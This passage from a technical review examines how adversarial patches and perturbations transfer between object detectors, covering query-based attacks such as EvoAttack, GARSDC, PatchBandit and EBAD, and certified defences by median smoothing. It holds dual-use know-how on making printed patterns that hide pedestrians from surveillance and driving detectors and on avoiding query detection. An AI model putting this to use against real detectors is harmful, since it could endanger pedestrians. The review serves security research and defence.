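Patches built on larger surrogates usually transferred better than those built on smaller surrogates from the same group. The large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were the best surrogates and also among the hardest models to attack. Patches built on YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred worst.

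RT-DETR's poor performance as a surrogate contradicts the lopsided result in *AdvSerial*, where the transformer was the better surrogate. Each result comes from one experiment, so neither supports a general rule about whether transformers make good surrogates. Bayer and colleagues also found that patches from almost every other group damaged YOLO-NAS more than patches built on YOLO-NAS did. If an attack using a detector's own gradients is weaker than a transferred one, the optimisation must have gone badly. Poor transfer from such a surrogate may therefore have little to do with how much it resembles the victim.

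*AdvSerial* tested patches on Sparse4D-v3, a victim further removed from the surrogate than any of these because it combines several cameras and successive frames to locate objects in three dimensions. The T-SEA patch barely changed the detector's failure rate, from 36.0% without an attack to 36.2%, while AdvSerial's own pattern raised it to 65.8%. The test also moved from street surveillance to driving scenes from the nuScenes dataset, so the detector's design was not the only change.

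### Backbones and newer detectors

After the 49 pairs, Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD with four surrogates together: a Faster R-CNN and an FCOS, both with ResNet-50, a YOLOv3 with Darknet-53, and an SSD. EBAD could check its images on a RetinaNet while building them. The team then sent the finished images unchanged to other detectors, so for these victims the attack was pure transfer. Nguyen and colleagues speak of 26 detectors, but their results table lists 23, including four that had helped to build the images. The other 19 fall into clear groups:

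| Unseen victims | Backbone | Relative mAP drop | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors, including Libra R-CNN and DETR | ResNet or ResNeXt | 20–28% | 5–6% |
| YOLOv3 | MobileNet | 9% | 2% |
| Four sizes of RTMDet, a newer one-stage detector | Own design | 10–12% | 4% |
| Five versions of GLIP | Swin Transformer | 6–14% | 2–4% |
| Two versions of Grounding DINO | Swin Transformer | 6–9% | 2–3% |

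Libra R-CNN lost the most (27.6%) and the larger Grounding DINO lost the least (6.1%). Like GLIP, Grounding DINO was trained on images paired with text.

In Nguyen and colleagues' results, a detector's backbone family predicts the damage from transferred attacks better than its age or type does. Every unseen victim with a ResNet or ResNeXt backbone lost more than 20% of its mAP, and every other one lost less than 14%. DETR, a transformer detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, lost 25%, while YOLOv3 with MobileNet, an old design with an unrelated backbone, lost 9%. Two of the four surrogates had ResNet-50 backbones, which may explain the pattern. Nguyen and colleagues conclude instead that newer detectors resist transferred attacks better, perhaps because of their architectures and larger training sets, but their figures fit the backbone explanation at least as well.

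In a second comparison from the same experiment, drops were also larger when a surrogate and the victim had related backbones. The team built images on two surrogates, pairing YOLOv3 with either the ResNet-based Faster R-CNN or the Swin-based GLIP. Replacing Faster R-CNN with GLIP raised the drop on the smaller Grounding DINO from 5.8% to 8.0%, but lowered it on Libra R-CNN from 19.8% to 12.1% and on DETR from 16.6% to 12.5%.

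However, the gain on Grounding DINO is small, and GLIP resembles it in both its backbone and its training on text. The evidence from old detectors outside the ResNet family comes from a single model. A cleaner test would compare two versions of Grounding DINO that differ only in their backbone.

Using more surrogates helped in every case. Attacks built on four surrogates caused a 25.5% drop on DETR, compared with 16.6% for attacks built on only Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. Even on Grounding DINO, images made with the four older detectors were slightly more effective than those made with the pair that included GLIP.

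Among the 49 single-surrogate pairs, the advantage of a shared backbone is less clear. Four of the seven detectors have a ResNet-50 backbone. When one of these was the victim, surrogates with the same backbone removed 9.9% of its mAP on average, compared with 7.9% for other surrogates. Most of that advantage comes from Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, whose perturbations transferred well to each other. Without those two pairs, the shared-backbone average is 8.5%. Sharing a backbone made no difference for DETR.

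Liang and colleagues take a more positive view of matching backbones. They surveyed the backbones of more than 40 detectors and found that over 80% used a ResNet, a ResNet with a feature pyramid, or a close relative such as ResNeXt. They attacked only nine detectors, using images perturbed with three surrogates (Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, SSD with VGG16, and GFL with a modified ResNet). Perturbations worked well on detectors of the surrogate's type, and those from the ResNet-based surrogate worked on most of the nine.

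Liang and colleagues also provide indirect evidence that different backbones give different perturbations. Their full method, GARSDC, starts from transferred images and then searches by querying the victim. On GFL, starting with one image built on a ResNet detector and one built on a VGG16 detector, instead of the ResNet detector alone, cut the average number of queries from 3,037 to 1,838. On another victim, YOLOX, it lowered the final mAP from 0.31 to 0.23. They attribute this to the variety of the starting images.

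Differences in method partly reconcile this with the failures between detectors that share a backbone, such as those of TOG in the tests by Chow and colleagues. Liang and colleagues group detectors into broad types, so "the same backbone" in their analysis often means the same family rather than the same network. They also used M-TIFGSM, an attack chosen for its transferability, whereas the TOG images came from ten plain gradient steps. They stopped after about 20 iterations because further steps gradually overfitted to the surrogate and transferred less well. A related backbone makes a perturbation more likely to work on the victim, but a poorly designed attack can still fail.

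The backbone's weights may affect transfer as much as its architecture does, which could explain why OSFD transferred so well between ResNet-50 detectors from one code library. None of these experiments compares a victim whose ResNet-50 started from the surrogate's weights with one whose ResNet-50 was trained from scratch. If shared weights help attacks transfer, a defender might block some of those attacks by training the backbone from scratch, without changing the detector's design.

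### Training data

The attacker has a large advantage in nearly all the experiments above because the surrogate and victim were trained on the same photographs and labels. The detectors in the 49 pairs, in *AdvSerial*, and in the tests by Bayer and colleagues all had weights trained on COCO. An attacker can't count on a company's private detector sharing training data with the surrogate.

To test whether shared training data helps attacks transfer, Staff and colleagues trained object detectors on different sets of images and attacked them with TOG. According to Bayer and colleagues' summary of the study, attacks transferred better between two detectors the more their training data overlapped. This is the most direct evidence that shared data matters for detectors, because the researchers deliberately varied the training sets. However, they tested only TOG, which often transfers poorly in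 its basic form. The effect of shared data might be larger or smaller for a stronger attack.

Bayer and colleagues optimised their patches on INRIA photographs and found that the patches still worked on COCO photographs, so an attacker can make a patch with one set of pictures and use it on another. The experiment didn't test whether the patches would work on a detector trained on different data, because the surrogates and the victims had all been trained on COCO.

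The same limit applies to Nazeri and colleagues' tests on KITTI, a set of driving photographs. They retrained all five detectors on KITTI before attacking them, so surrogate and victim again shared training data. The transfer rate from DETR to Faster R-CNN under PGD rose from 55% on COCO to 78% on KITTI. However, Faster R-CNN had an unusually high clean AP of 0.553 on KITTI, so its AP had more room to fall. In relative terms, its AP fell by about 47%, while DETR's fell by 88%.

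Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, argue that shared data has inflated results across the field. They study image classifiers. In the 18 earlier attacks they list, the surrogate and the victim always had the same class labels and nearly always had overlapping training data. In their view, a black-box attacker should not know the victim's dataset or number of classes.

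One explanation for transfer is that two networks that learn the same data well represent it in similar ways, even if their individual weights differ, so a perturbation that disrupts one representation will probably disrupt the other. On this account, if the networks learn from different images or different lists of classes, their representations diverge and the perturbation is less likely to transfer.

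To test this, they collected about 2 million images from Flickr, Google and other public sources, covering the ImageNet classes. They picked 25 classes, removed irrelevant pictures by hand, and trained surrogates on 2, 14 or 25 classes with roughly 1,000 images per class. They then trained Poursaeed and colleagues' generator against these surrogates and used its output to attack ordinary ImageNet classifiers. With two-class surrogates, the attack lowered the classifiers' accuracy by an average of 11% to 14%. A version of the generator with about half as many parameters lowered it by 14% to 21%.

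Poursaeed and colleagues originally reported much stronger transfer between classifiers all trained on ImageNet, but data isn't the only reason for the contrast. A surrogate that only has to separate two classes learns much less than one that has to separate a thousand, and Poursaeed and colleagues measured how often answers changed, not how much accuracy fell. Jalwana and colleagues are right that shared data makes transfer look easier than it would be against an unknown system, but these figures don't establish how much easier, especially for detectors.

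CDA's chest X-ray surrogate was an extreme case because its domain, classes and task all differed from those of its victims. Most attackers would have a surrogate that matches the victim more closely than that, but less closely than if both were trained on the same public dataset. Hardly any experiments cover these intermediate cases.

Attacks that change an object instead of its pixels might depend less on a dataset. *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) generates a 3D figure resembling a pedestrian and places it in driving scenes from nuScenes. A language model edits the text prompts that control the figure's shape and clothing until it evades both a camera-based detector and one that also uses lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. The figure has to evade both detectors from four angles, so each attempt takes eight queries.

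An attacker could insert such a figure into scenes from another dataset without optimising it again. Success would suggest that the figure doesn't depend on the nuScenes scenes. But it would be weak evidence against the need for shared training data, because Agent-OBJ has no surrogate. It selects its figures using the confidence scores of the detectors under attack, which a transfer attack doesn't have. The test would be comparable to a transfer attack only if both the scenes and the detectors were new.

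### Size, resizing and compression

Even when the surrogate and victim detectors are well matched, transfer depends on object size. In the four-surrogate test by Nguyen and colleagues, every unseen victim lost a larger share of its mAP on small objects (those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels) than on large ones. A Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 lost 33% of its mAP on small objects and 21% on large ones. The larger Grounding DINO lost 14% on small objects and 3.5% on large ones.

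An average over all objects can therefore hide both the attack's failure on large objects and its danger to small ones. The attack had almost no effect on Grounding DINO's detection of large, close objects, but distant pedestrians may be small enough to be at more risk. Some of the extra damage to small objects may come from noise alone, since a few altered pixels make up a much larger part of a tiny object, but Nguyen and colleagues do not give separate noise figures for each object size.

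The victim's software usually resizes an image before it reaches the network, and the image may also have been compressed. In tests by Chow and colleagues, resizing alone removed most of the effect of some attacks. Compression slightly weakened TransRPN, but that result comes from one detector and a fairly strong perturbation, so it is weak evidence about fainter perturbations, whose fine detail compression might remove. Attacks could just as plausibly fail because the victim's software crops or sharpens the image or changes its colour or contrast, and an attacker who can't see the software can't prepare for the exact combination.

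### Printing and viewing angle

A printed patch has to survive a printer, a camera and a moving wearer. Attackers prepare for this while optimising. The usual technique is Expectation over Transformation, which Nguyen and colleagues write as

δ* = argmin_δ E_{t∼T}[L(t(x + δ))].

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, T is the set of transformations the attacker expects, and L is the attack's loss. The attacker searches for the patch that works best on average over many altered views, rather than on one image. The search covers only the conditions in T, so a patch optimised for views from the front may fail when the camera is overhead.

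Printers can't reproduce every colour either. A common remedy is to add a non-printability score,

L_nps = Σ_{i,j} min_{c∈C} |p_{ij} − c|,

where p_{ij} is the colour of one pixel of the patch and C is a set of colours the printer can produce. The score is zero if every pixel has a printable colour. Another term discourages sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, because a camera may blur them.

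With such preparations, *AdvSerial* reports a success rate of about 90% on YOLOv5 in digital tests and 74.8% in physical tests. In a simulation, its pattern worked almost every time at camera angles from ground level up to 60 degrees, but in only 57% of cases when the camera was nearly overhead, because the head and shoulders then cover most of the pattern. Some older designs that repeat a texture over the whole garment did better at these near-overhead angles.

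In simulation, the pattern's success rate was at least 95% when the camera passed behind the person. On real clothing, its success rate against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 fell almost to zero from some rear angles. The two tests changed the viewpoint in different ways, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason not to trust simulated results alone.

Movement also weakened the attack, because it hides parts of an adversarial pattern and exposes more of the body. In videos of people wearing a pattern trained against YOLOv5, the detection rate was 9% when they stood still, 29% when they swung their arms and 36% when they walked, compared with 100% without the pattern.

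In simulated scenes, the pattern built on YOLOv5 succeeded in 35% of cases on a sunny day and 67% on a clear night. Much of this gap reflects the failure rate without any attack, which was 6% in the sun and 31% at night. Subtracting these baselines leaves about 29 percentage points in daylight and 36 at night.

Yan and colleagues also printed their patch at 24 by 24 centimetres. They photographed it from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials per combination. They report high success rates overall, with the best results straight on and at 1 to 1.5 metres. They describe 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance, but the AdvSerial team recorded people at 5 to 30 metres. A patch that works at 1.5 metres may cover only a few pixels in footage from a street camera.

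These physical tests show that viewing conditions can defeat a patch. They are weaker evidence about transfer, because the pattern in the posture test was trained against the same type of detector it faced. An attacker without access to the victim detector has to overcome both the differences between detectors and real-world distortions, and their effects may add up.

| Condition | Evidence | Strength of evidence |
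|---|---|---|
| Different detector design | Nguyen and colleagues: most of 42 black-box pairs were only slightly above noise. Nazeri and colleagues: DETR images still damaged Faster R-CNN | Moderate: training data held fixed, but the attack in the 42 pairs was weak |
| Patches from YOLO to Faster R-CNN | *AdvSerial*: 4–30% success, with a conflicting 79%. Yan and colleagues: large falls in mAP | Conflicting: different measures, images and controls |
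| Transformer as surrogate | *AdvSerial*: good transfer to YOLO. Bayer and colleagues: poor transfer | Conflicting: different transformers |
| Unrelated backbone | Nguyen and colleagues: drops of 6–14%, against 20–28% for the ResNet family. Liang and colleagues: better transfer within a type | Moderate: age and training also differ |
| Different training data | Staff and colleagues, as Bayer and colleagues describe them: less overlap, less transfer. Jalwana and colleagues: weak attacks from independent data | Limited: one study of detectors, one of classifiers |
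| Large objects | Nguyen and colleagues: smaller losses than on small objects for all 19 unseen victims | Moderate: consistent, but no noise control by size |
| Resizing | Chow and colleagues: large losses for some attacks | Moderate: several attacks and sizes, one victim |
| Compression | TransRPN: slight weakening | Weak: one attack, one victim |
| Overhead or rear view, movement | *AdvSerial*: from near-total success to near-total failure | Good for patches in general, weak for transfer |

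## Can any black-box attack guarantee success?

A transfer attack can't guarantee success, because an image that fools the surrogate may not fool the victim, and the attacker can't rule this out without querying the victim. An attacker who does query the victim can check whether an image works, but may reach the query limit before finding one that does. A defender, however, can sometimes prove that no perturbation below a certain size will change a detector's output much.

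### Why fooling the surrogate proves nothing about the victim

Let f be the surrogate, g the victim and x a clean image that both handle correctly. For a perturbation budget ε, the perturbations that work on the surrogate form the set

A_f = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f errs on x + δ}.

Let A_f be the set of perturbations that work on the surrogate f, and A_g the set that work on the victim g. A transfer attack picks a perturbation δ from A_f and succeeds on the victim only if δ is also in A_g. To guarantee success, the attacker would have to know that A_g contains every perturbation the attack might pick. That depends on g, which the attacker can't see.

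Any given attack will fail against some possible victim model, however good the surrogate is. If an attack fools a model f by adding a perturbation δ to an image x, another model g could give the same output as f on every image except x + δ, where it gives the right answer. The attacker could test both models on millions of ordinary photographs without finding a difference.

That victim is contrived, but two simple linear models have the same problem. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and each model reports a person if its score is above zero:

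f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂

g(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.2

The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.25. The best attack on f lowers x₁ and raises x₂, while the best attack on g lowers both.

| Image | Pixels | Surrogate's score f | Victim's score g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.60, 0.60) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Attack built on the surrogate | (0.35, 0.85) | −0.15 | 0.85 |
| Attack built on the victim | (0.35, 0.35) | 0.35 | −0.15 |

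The attack built on the surrogate f raises the victim's score. A different perturbation of the same size fools the victim, but none within this budget fools both models. Even if the attacker lowers x₁ as far as possible, f still detects a person unless x₂ rises by at least 0.10. Any perturbation that fools f therefore lowers the victim's score by at most 0.05, but the score would have to fall by 0.60 to fool the victim. More gradient steps on f, or a generator trained against it, would not help.

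A budget of 0.36 allows the image (0.24, 0.48), which reduces both scores to zero. But an attacker who sees only f would choose (0.24, 0.96), which lowers f further but raises the victim's score to 0.96. An attacker with several different surrogates has a better chance of finding a perturbation that also works on the victim.

### What theory offers instead of a guarantee

Theory can describe what makes transfer more likely. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, approximated the victim's loss by a straight line near the clean image. If the attacker takes a step of L2 size ε along the surrogate's gradient, this approximation gives a change in the victim's loss of

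ε ‖∇ℓ_g(x)‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The attack does most damage if the victim's loss is sensitive to its input and the gradients point the same way. In the two-pixel example, the gradients (2, −1) and (1, 2) are at right angles, so cos θ is zero and such a step would leave the victim's score unchanged. (The attack in the table raised it because an L∞ attack moves both pixels equally far, which is not quite the direction of the gradient.)

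Demontis and colleagues add that the surrogate's loss should vary smoothly. A complex model can have a bumpy loss, so the attack may stop at a local optimum that exists only in that model. They tested classifiers from logistic regression to neural networks on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, and simpler surrogates typically worked better.

*TRS* (2021) gives a lower bound on transfer that doesn't rely on the straight-line approximation. It concerns targeted attacks, and counts a transfer if both classifiers label the clean image correctly and both give the altered image the attacker's chosen label. For an L2 budget ε, the probability of this is at least

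(1 − α) − (η_f + η_g) − [ε(1 + α) + c_f(1 − α)] / (c_g + ε) − [ε(1 − α) / (c_g + ε)] √(2 − 2S).

Here α limits how often the attack fails on the surrogate, and η_f and η_g are the two models' error rates on clean images. S is the lowest cosine similarity between their gradients over all images and labels. The quantities c_f and c_g compare each model's losses before and after the attack, relative to the size of its gradient. They also depend on β, which limits how fast the gradients can change from one image to another and is zero for a linear model. The last term is zero if the gradients always point the same way, and grows as they diverge.

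An attacker can't use this formula to predict success, because S, β and c_g all require the victim's gradients. Even with those gradients, the bound can be uninformative. If the surrogate and the victim are the same model, every attack that succeeds on one succeeds on the other. But c_f, a maximum over images, is then at least as large as c_g, a minimum, so the bound is never above zero (assuming that c_g + ε is positive).

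Even a useful bound, such as 0.9, would allow the attack to fail on one image in ten. Both analyses also concern classifiers, so they don't directly apply to detectors.

The theory is more useful to defenders, who can measure their own models. *TRS* also gives an upper bound on how well attacks transfer, which is low between smooth models whose gradients are nearly perpendicular. Smoothness is needed because two decision boundaries can wiggle in different directions while staying close together. *TRS* therefore trained groups of classifiers to be smooth and to have dissimilar gradients, which made the groups harder to attack.

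### EvoAttack searches without a surrogate

Chan and Cheng avoid the problem of transfer by querying the victim directly. EvoAttack is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines and randomly alters them, and favours the best. Each candidate is an altered copy of the image. Its fitness score is the total confidence of the objects that the victim still detects:

F(x′) = Σ s_i, over all detections with s_i ≥ 0.7.

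The attack tries to lower this score. If the victim detects three objects with confidences of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, the score is 2.55. A change that lowers the last confidence to 0.68 removes that object from the sum, leaving 1.80. The search succeeds when no detections remain.

In each generation, the program sends the candidates to the victim, sorts them by score, and combines parts of different candidates to make new ones. It then changes a few random pixels inside the boxes the victim predicted in the previous generation, since most pixels elsewhere have little effect on the detections.

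The number of pixels changed per generation starts small so that easy images are altered only slightly. In Chan and Cheng's example, where an object's box covers 160 by 200 pixels, the number rises from one to 50 by generation 750, then jumps to about 320 and reaches about 850 by generation 2,000. Compared with a fixed mutation rate, this schedule reduced altered pixels by 31% on average, and by 82% on easy images.

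The same program can attack any detector that returns boxes and confidence scores. Chan and Cheng tested it on a RetinaNet and a Faster R-CNN with 30 COCO photographs, and on another RetinaNet with 30 Waymo driving images. *Evoattack*, the journal version, adds YOLOv5 and data for aerial vehicles. On Faster R-CNN, the search removed every detection from all 30 photographs, but a sample that small is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The confidence threshold of 0.7 also made success easier, because an object with a confidence of 0.69 counted as missed.

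The method fails if any detection remains after 2,000 generations, when the program stops searching. With 16 candidates per generation, that can mean about 32,000 detector runs for one image. On Faster R-CNN, searches for 24 of the 30 photographs went past the point at which the program starts changing many more pixels. If that point was generation 750, as in the example, each of those photographs took at least 12,000 detector runs.

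Unlike a pure transfer attack, EvoAttack checks whether it has succeeded. However, this check takes only one query, and an attacker with a finished transfer image can also send it to the victim once and look at the result. EvoAttack uses its remaining queries to search for a successful image.

With unlimited queries, an attacker could guarantee success whenever success is possible, by trying every image within the budget. A 640 by 500 colour image has 960,000 pixel values, and a budget of 8 allows up to 17 versions of each, so the number of candidates has about 1.2 million digits. Any practical attack tries a tiny fraction of these candidates and may miss the ones that work. Without a budget, success is trivial to guarantee, because no detector finds a pedestrian in a completely black image.

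### Better searches still miss some perturbations

*Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented PRFA, which searches regions instead of single pixels. PRFA places square perturbations near the detected objects and reverses the sign of each change in half of the square. This pushes neighbouring parts of an object in opposite directions, so the detector is more likely to split the object into several wrong boxes. PRFA can try several squares in one query, and it keeps the changes if they make the victim's output worse. The perturbation budget was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 out of 255, and the limit was 4,000 queries per image.

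On 100 COCO images, PRFA lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.51 to 0.21 with an average of 3,331 queries. This average is so close to the query limit that many searches probably reached it.

Tests on other detectors show that PRFA can miss stronger perturbations. When Liang and colleagues used PRFA directly on YOLOv3, thousands of queries lowered the detector's mAP from 0.45 to 0.24. The images they had made by querying FCOS, another detector, lowered it to 0.16 under the same budget. A transfer attack can therefore sometimes do better than a direct search, although the attacker can't know this in advance.

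GARSDC, the later search by some of the same researchers, improves its two transferred starting images with a genetic algorithm that works on small, randomly chosen regions and splits each region into parts. Its objective rewards false detections as well as missed objects, because false boxes can prevent a slightly worse box from replacing the one the attack removed. Liang and colleagues compared the two methods with the same limit of 4,000 queries:

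| Victim | Clean mAP | mAP under PRFA | PRFA queries | mAP under GARSDC | GARSDC queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.20 | 3,500 | 0.04 | 1,837 |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.23 | 3,395 | 0.15 | 3,106 |
| GFL | 0.59 | 0.31 | 3,570 | 0.16 | 1,838 |
| CenterNet | 0.44 | 0.25 | 3,697 | 0.12 | 2,817 |
| YOLOX | 0.52 | 0.31 | 3,220 | 0.23 | 2,691 |
| DetectoRS | 0.61 | 0.41 | 3,925 | 0.28 | 2,938 |

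GARSDC did better on every detector. Its abstract says it reduces queries "by about 1000 times", but the figures show about 1,000 fewer queries per image, a reduction of roughly 30%. Results also varied widely between detectors, with ATSS losing 93% of its mAP and DetectoRS keeping almost half. Neither paper reports a success rate, so these figures don't show how many images the search failed on.

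Much of GARSDC's advantage comes from the transferred images. In an ablation on GFL, PRFA reduced mAP to 0.31 from its usual starting point and to 0.21 from a transferred one. A genetic search over the whole image did poorly on YOLOX, reducing mAP only to 0.42 even with a transferred start. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the huge number of pixel values, which is presumably also why EvoAttack needs so many generations, although it searches only inside the boxes. GARSDC's more efficient search therefore relies on the kind of surrogate models that Chan and Cheng wanted to avoid, although an attacker can download both (a Faster R-CNN and an SSD).

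*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) introduces PatchBandit, a more recent query attack that uses patches. It learns which positions on the image work best, adjusts the patch's pixels by trying random variations, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. An attack counts as a success if the confidence of the class that initially scored highest falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less.

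| Victim | Success rate | Median patch area | Median queries, main results | Median queries, patch-size comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% of the image | 1,079 | 49 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 177 | 8 |
| YOLOS, a transformer | 59.1% | 8.3% | 290 | 290 |

The last two columns should agree, because they describe the same method with the same success rates. MohajerAnsari and colleagues use the figure of 49 when they say that PatchBandit needs over three orders of magnitude fewer queries than BBNP, which searches a frozen GAN using 110,000 candidate patches. With the figure of 1,079, the difference is about two orders of magnitude. The query counts are also for different tasks, because BBNP's patches work on many images, while each PatchBandit patch is for one image.

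Part of PatchBandit's success may come from covering the object. In the patch-size comparison, a patch with a fixed width of 160 pixels succeeded on 71% of images on YOLOv5 and 80% on Faster R-CNN, with a median of only five or six queries, which is hardly enough to design an effective pattern. Testing a plain grey patch would have shown how much covering alone achieves, but the results don't include one. PatchBandit still failed on 10% to 41% of images, depending on the detector.

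### EBAD adjusts its surrogates to the victim

An attacker can use far fewer queries by adjusting how much each surrogate influences the attack instead of searching over pixels. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) developed this idea for classifiers in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*. With 20 surrogates, their attack made the victim model assign a chosen wrong label over 90% of the time, using about three queries on average. They had found that perturbations that fool all the surrogates "do not guarantee success on unseen victim models", so the attack uses feedback from the victim.

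EBAD adapts the method to detectors. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, build the altered image by minimising a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses,

Σ_i α_i L_i(f_i(x), y*),

where y* is the false output the attacker wants. Classifiers usually have losses of similar size, but detectors do not. In their tests, YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times that of Faster R-CNN, so an unweighted sum almost ignored Faster R-CNN. EBAD therefore starts with the weights

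α_i = (Σ_j L_j) / (N L_i),

where N is the number of surrogates. If the two losses are 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, and each surrogate contributes 30.5 to the sum.

The program then sends the image to the victim. If the attack fails, it raises or lowers one weight, builds a new image and queries the victim again. It keeps whichever weight brings the victim closest to the false output. With two surrogates, it has to adjust only two weights, rather than hundreds of thousands of pixel values. The table shows how often EBAD gave an object the chosen wrong label on 500 PASCAL VOC images, with a budget of 10 and at most five queries.

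| Victim | Equal weights | Balanced weights | Balanced, then adjusted to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 11.6% | 30.9% | 53.2% |
| Libra R-CNN | 9.2% | 33.4% | 56.6% |
| FoveaBox | 9.0% | 27.2% | 47.2% |
| FreeAnchor | 13.4% | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| DETR | 5.6% | 12.2% | 29.0% |

Balancing the weights more than doubled the success rate on every victim without any feedback, so some transfer failures come from combining surrogates poorly. Feedback added another 17 to 23 percentage points, although part of this gain may come from having several attempts. With five surrogates, the rates rose to between 53% and 78%.

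These rates are high for an attack that has to produce a particular wrong label, but EBAD still failed on at least a fifth of the images. It can only produce perturbations optimised against some weighting of its surrogates. If none of those fools the victim, further queries won't help. Most of the improvement came from the first two queries. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that EBAD depends on a diverse set of surrogates and needs more memory and computation than an attack on a single model.

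Nguyen and colleagues independently tested EBAD on a Faster R-CNN and a YOLOv3 that also served as its surrogates, and found no benefit from additional queries. Ten queries lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by 22.6%, and a single query lowered it by 23.6%. The typical pixel change shrank from about 10 to about 5 during the attack, which could explain why mAP did not fall further. But mAP does not measure whether EBAD reached its goal, because EBAD stops once the targeted object has the chosen wrong label, even if other objects keep correct boxes.

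### Would anyone notice the queries?

Nguyen and colleagues object that attacks with 5,000 to 100,000 queries are impractical because defence mechanisms may easily detect repeated queries. They capped their own tests at ten. EvoAttack uses up to 32,000 queries, and PRFA and GARSDC use up to 4,000, all far above that cap. Only EBAD fits comfortably within it. The objection seems strongest for an online service, which can record who sends thousands of nearly identical images, charge for each one or block the account. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a system that detects such queries, so it remains unclear how many would go undetected.

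The objection is weaker if the attacker owns a copy of the product. Someone who buys a security camera and can feed images into it may be able to query it at home without the manufacturer noticing. At 30 images a second, 32,000 queries take about 18 minutes. The attacker would still need the camera's confidence scores, which many products don't show to users.

Chan and Cheng also intend EvoAttack as a tool for testing a detector before its release. A developer who runs it doesn't need to hide the queries, and a failed search is less of a problem than for an attacker. But the failure doesn't show that the detector is safe, because the search may have missed a perturbation that works. The developer needs a proof to rule out every perturbation.

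### What the defender can prove

Certified detection provides such a proof for small perturbations. Chiang and colleagues (2020) developed a version called median smoothing, which, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, combines a detector's predictions for many copies of the input, each with different random noise added. It takes the median of each output, such as the position of a box's left edge.

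The median works better than the mean here because a few copies can produce wildly wrong boxes. One extreme value can move the mean far, but the median hardly moves unless about half the copies change.

The proof uses the fact that a small perturbation only slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ, let m be the median output and let q_p(x) be the value below which a share p of the outputs for the clean image falls. For every perturbation δ with an L2 size of at most ε,

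q_{Φ(−ε/σ)}(x) ≤ m(x + δ) ≤ q_{Φ(ε/σ)}(x),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is half of σ, the two limits are roughly the 31st and 69th percentiles. Suppose that 31% of the noisy copies put a box's left edge at or below pixel 98, and 69% put it at or below pixel 104. Then no perturbation of that size can move the median edge outside the range from 98 to 104. This holds for white-box attacks as well as black-box ones, and for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

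The defender needs a limit for each of the box's four coordinates. If the box still has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box in the worst case, the defender has certified its position. The defender also has to certify that the box and its label don't disappear, and to work out which boxes in different copies of the image belong to the same object.

This protection takes a lot of computation because the detector has to process every noisy copy. A program can only estimate the percentiles from a sample, and extreme percentiles need large samples. Being 99.9% sure that the largest sampled value is above the upper limit takes at least 40 copies if ε equals σ, about 300 if ε is twice σ and about 5,100 if it is three times σ. At the 0.14 seconds per image that Faster R-CNN took in the tests by Chow and colleagues, 300 copies would take 42 seconds, which is far too slow for a moving car.

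Noise also makes objects harder to find. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 on the 0–255 scale, is much stronger than the random noise in the earlier control experiments. The defender can use less noise, but the guarantee then covers only smaller perturbations.

The certified size is also tiny compared with the budgets of most attacks. With σ and ε both 0.25, the guarantee covers an even change of only about 0.12 out of 255 to each of the 270,000 values in a 300 by 300 colour image. An attacker who changes each value by 8 out of 255 produces a perturbation with an L2 size of 16.3, which is 65 times σ. At that size, the two limits are so extreme that they rule out practically nothing. To bring the perturbation down to three times σ, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of 5.4, over five times the full range of a pixel, which would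 hide the picture.

This method can't handle patches either, because a patch that covers 1% of the same image can have an L2 size of up to 52. Patches require other defenses, such as Xiang and Mittal's method, which uses an image classifier to check the detector's predictions. Nguyen and colleagues say that it flags predictions without enough supporting evidence as possible attacks. An alert prevents a silent failure but doesn't restore the missing detection. It may also be enough for an attacker who only wants to make a vehicle stop.

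Within a certificate's narrow range, though, no attack can succeed. If the defender has proved that every perturbation up to a given size leaves an acceptable box with the right label, the set A_g is empty for that size, whatever surrogate the attacker uses and however many queries they make.
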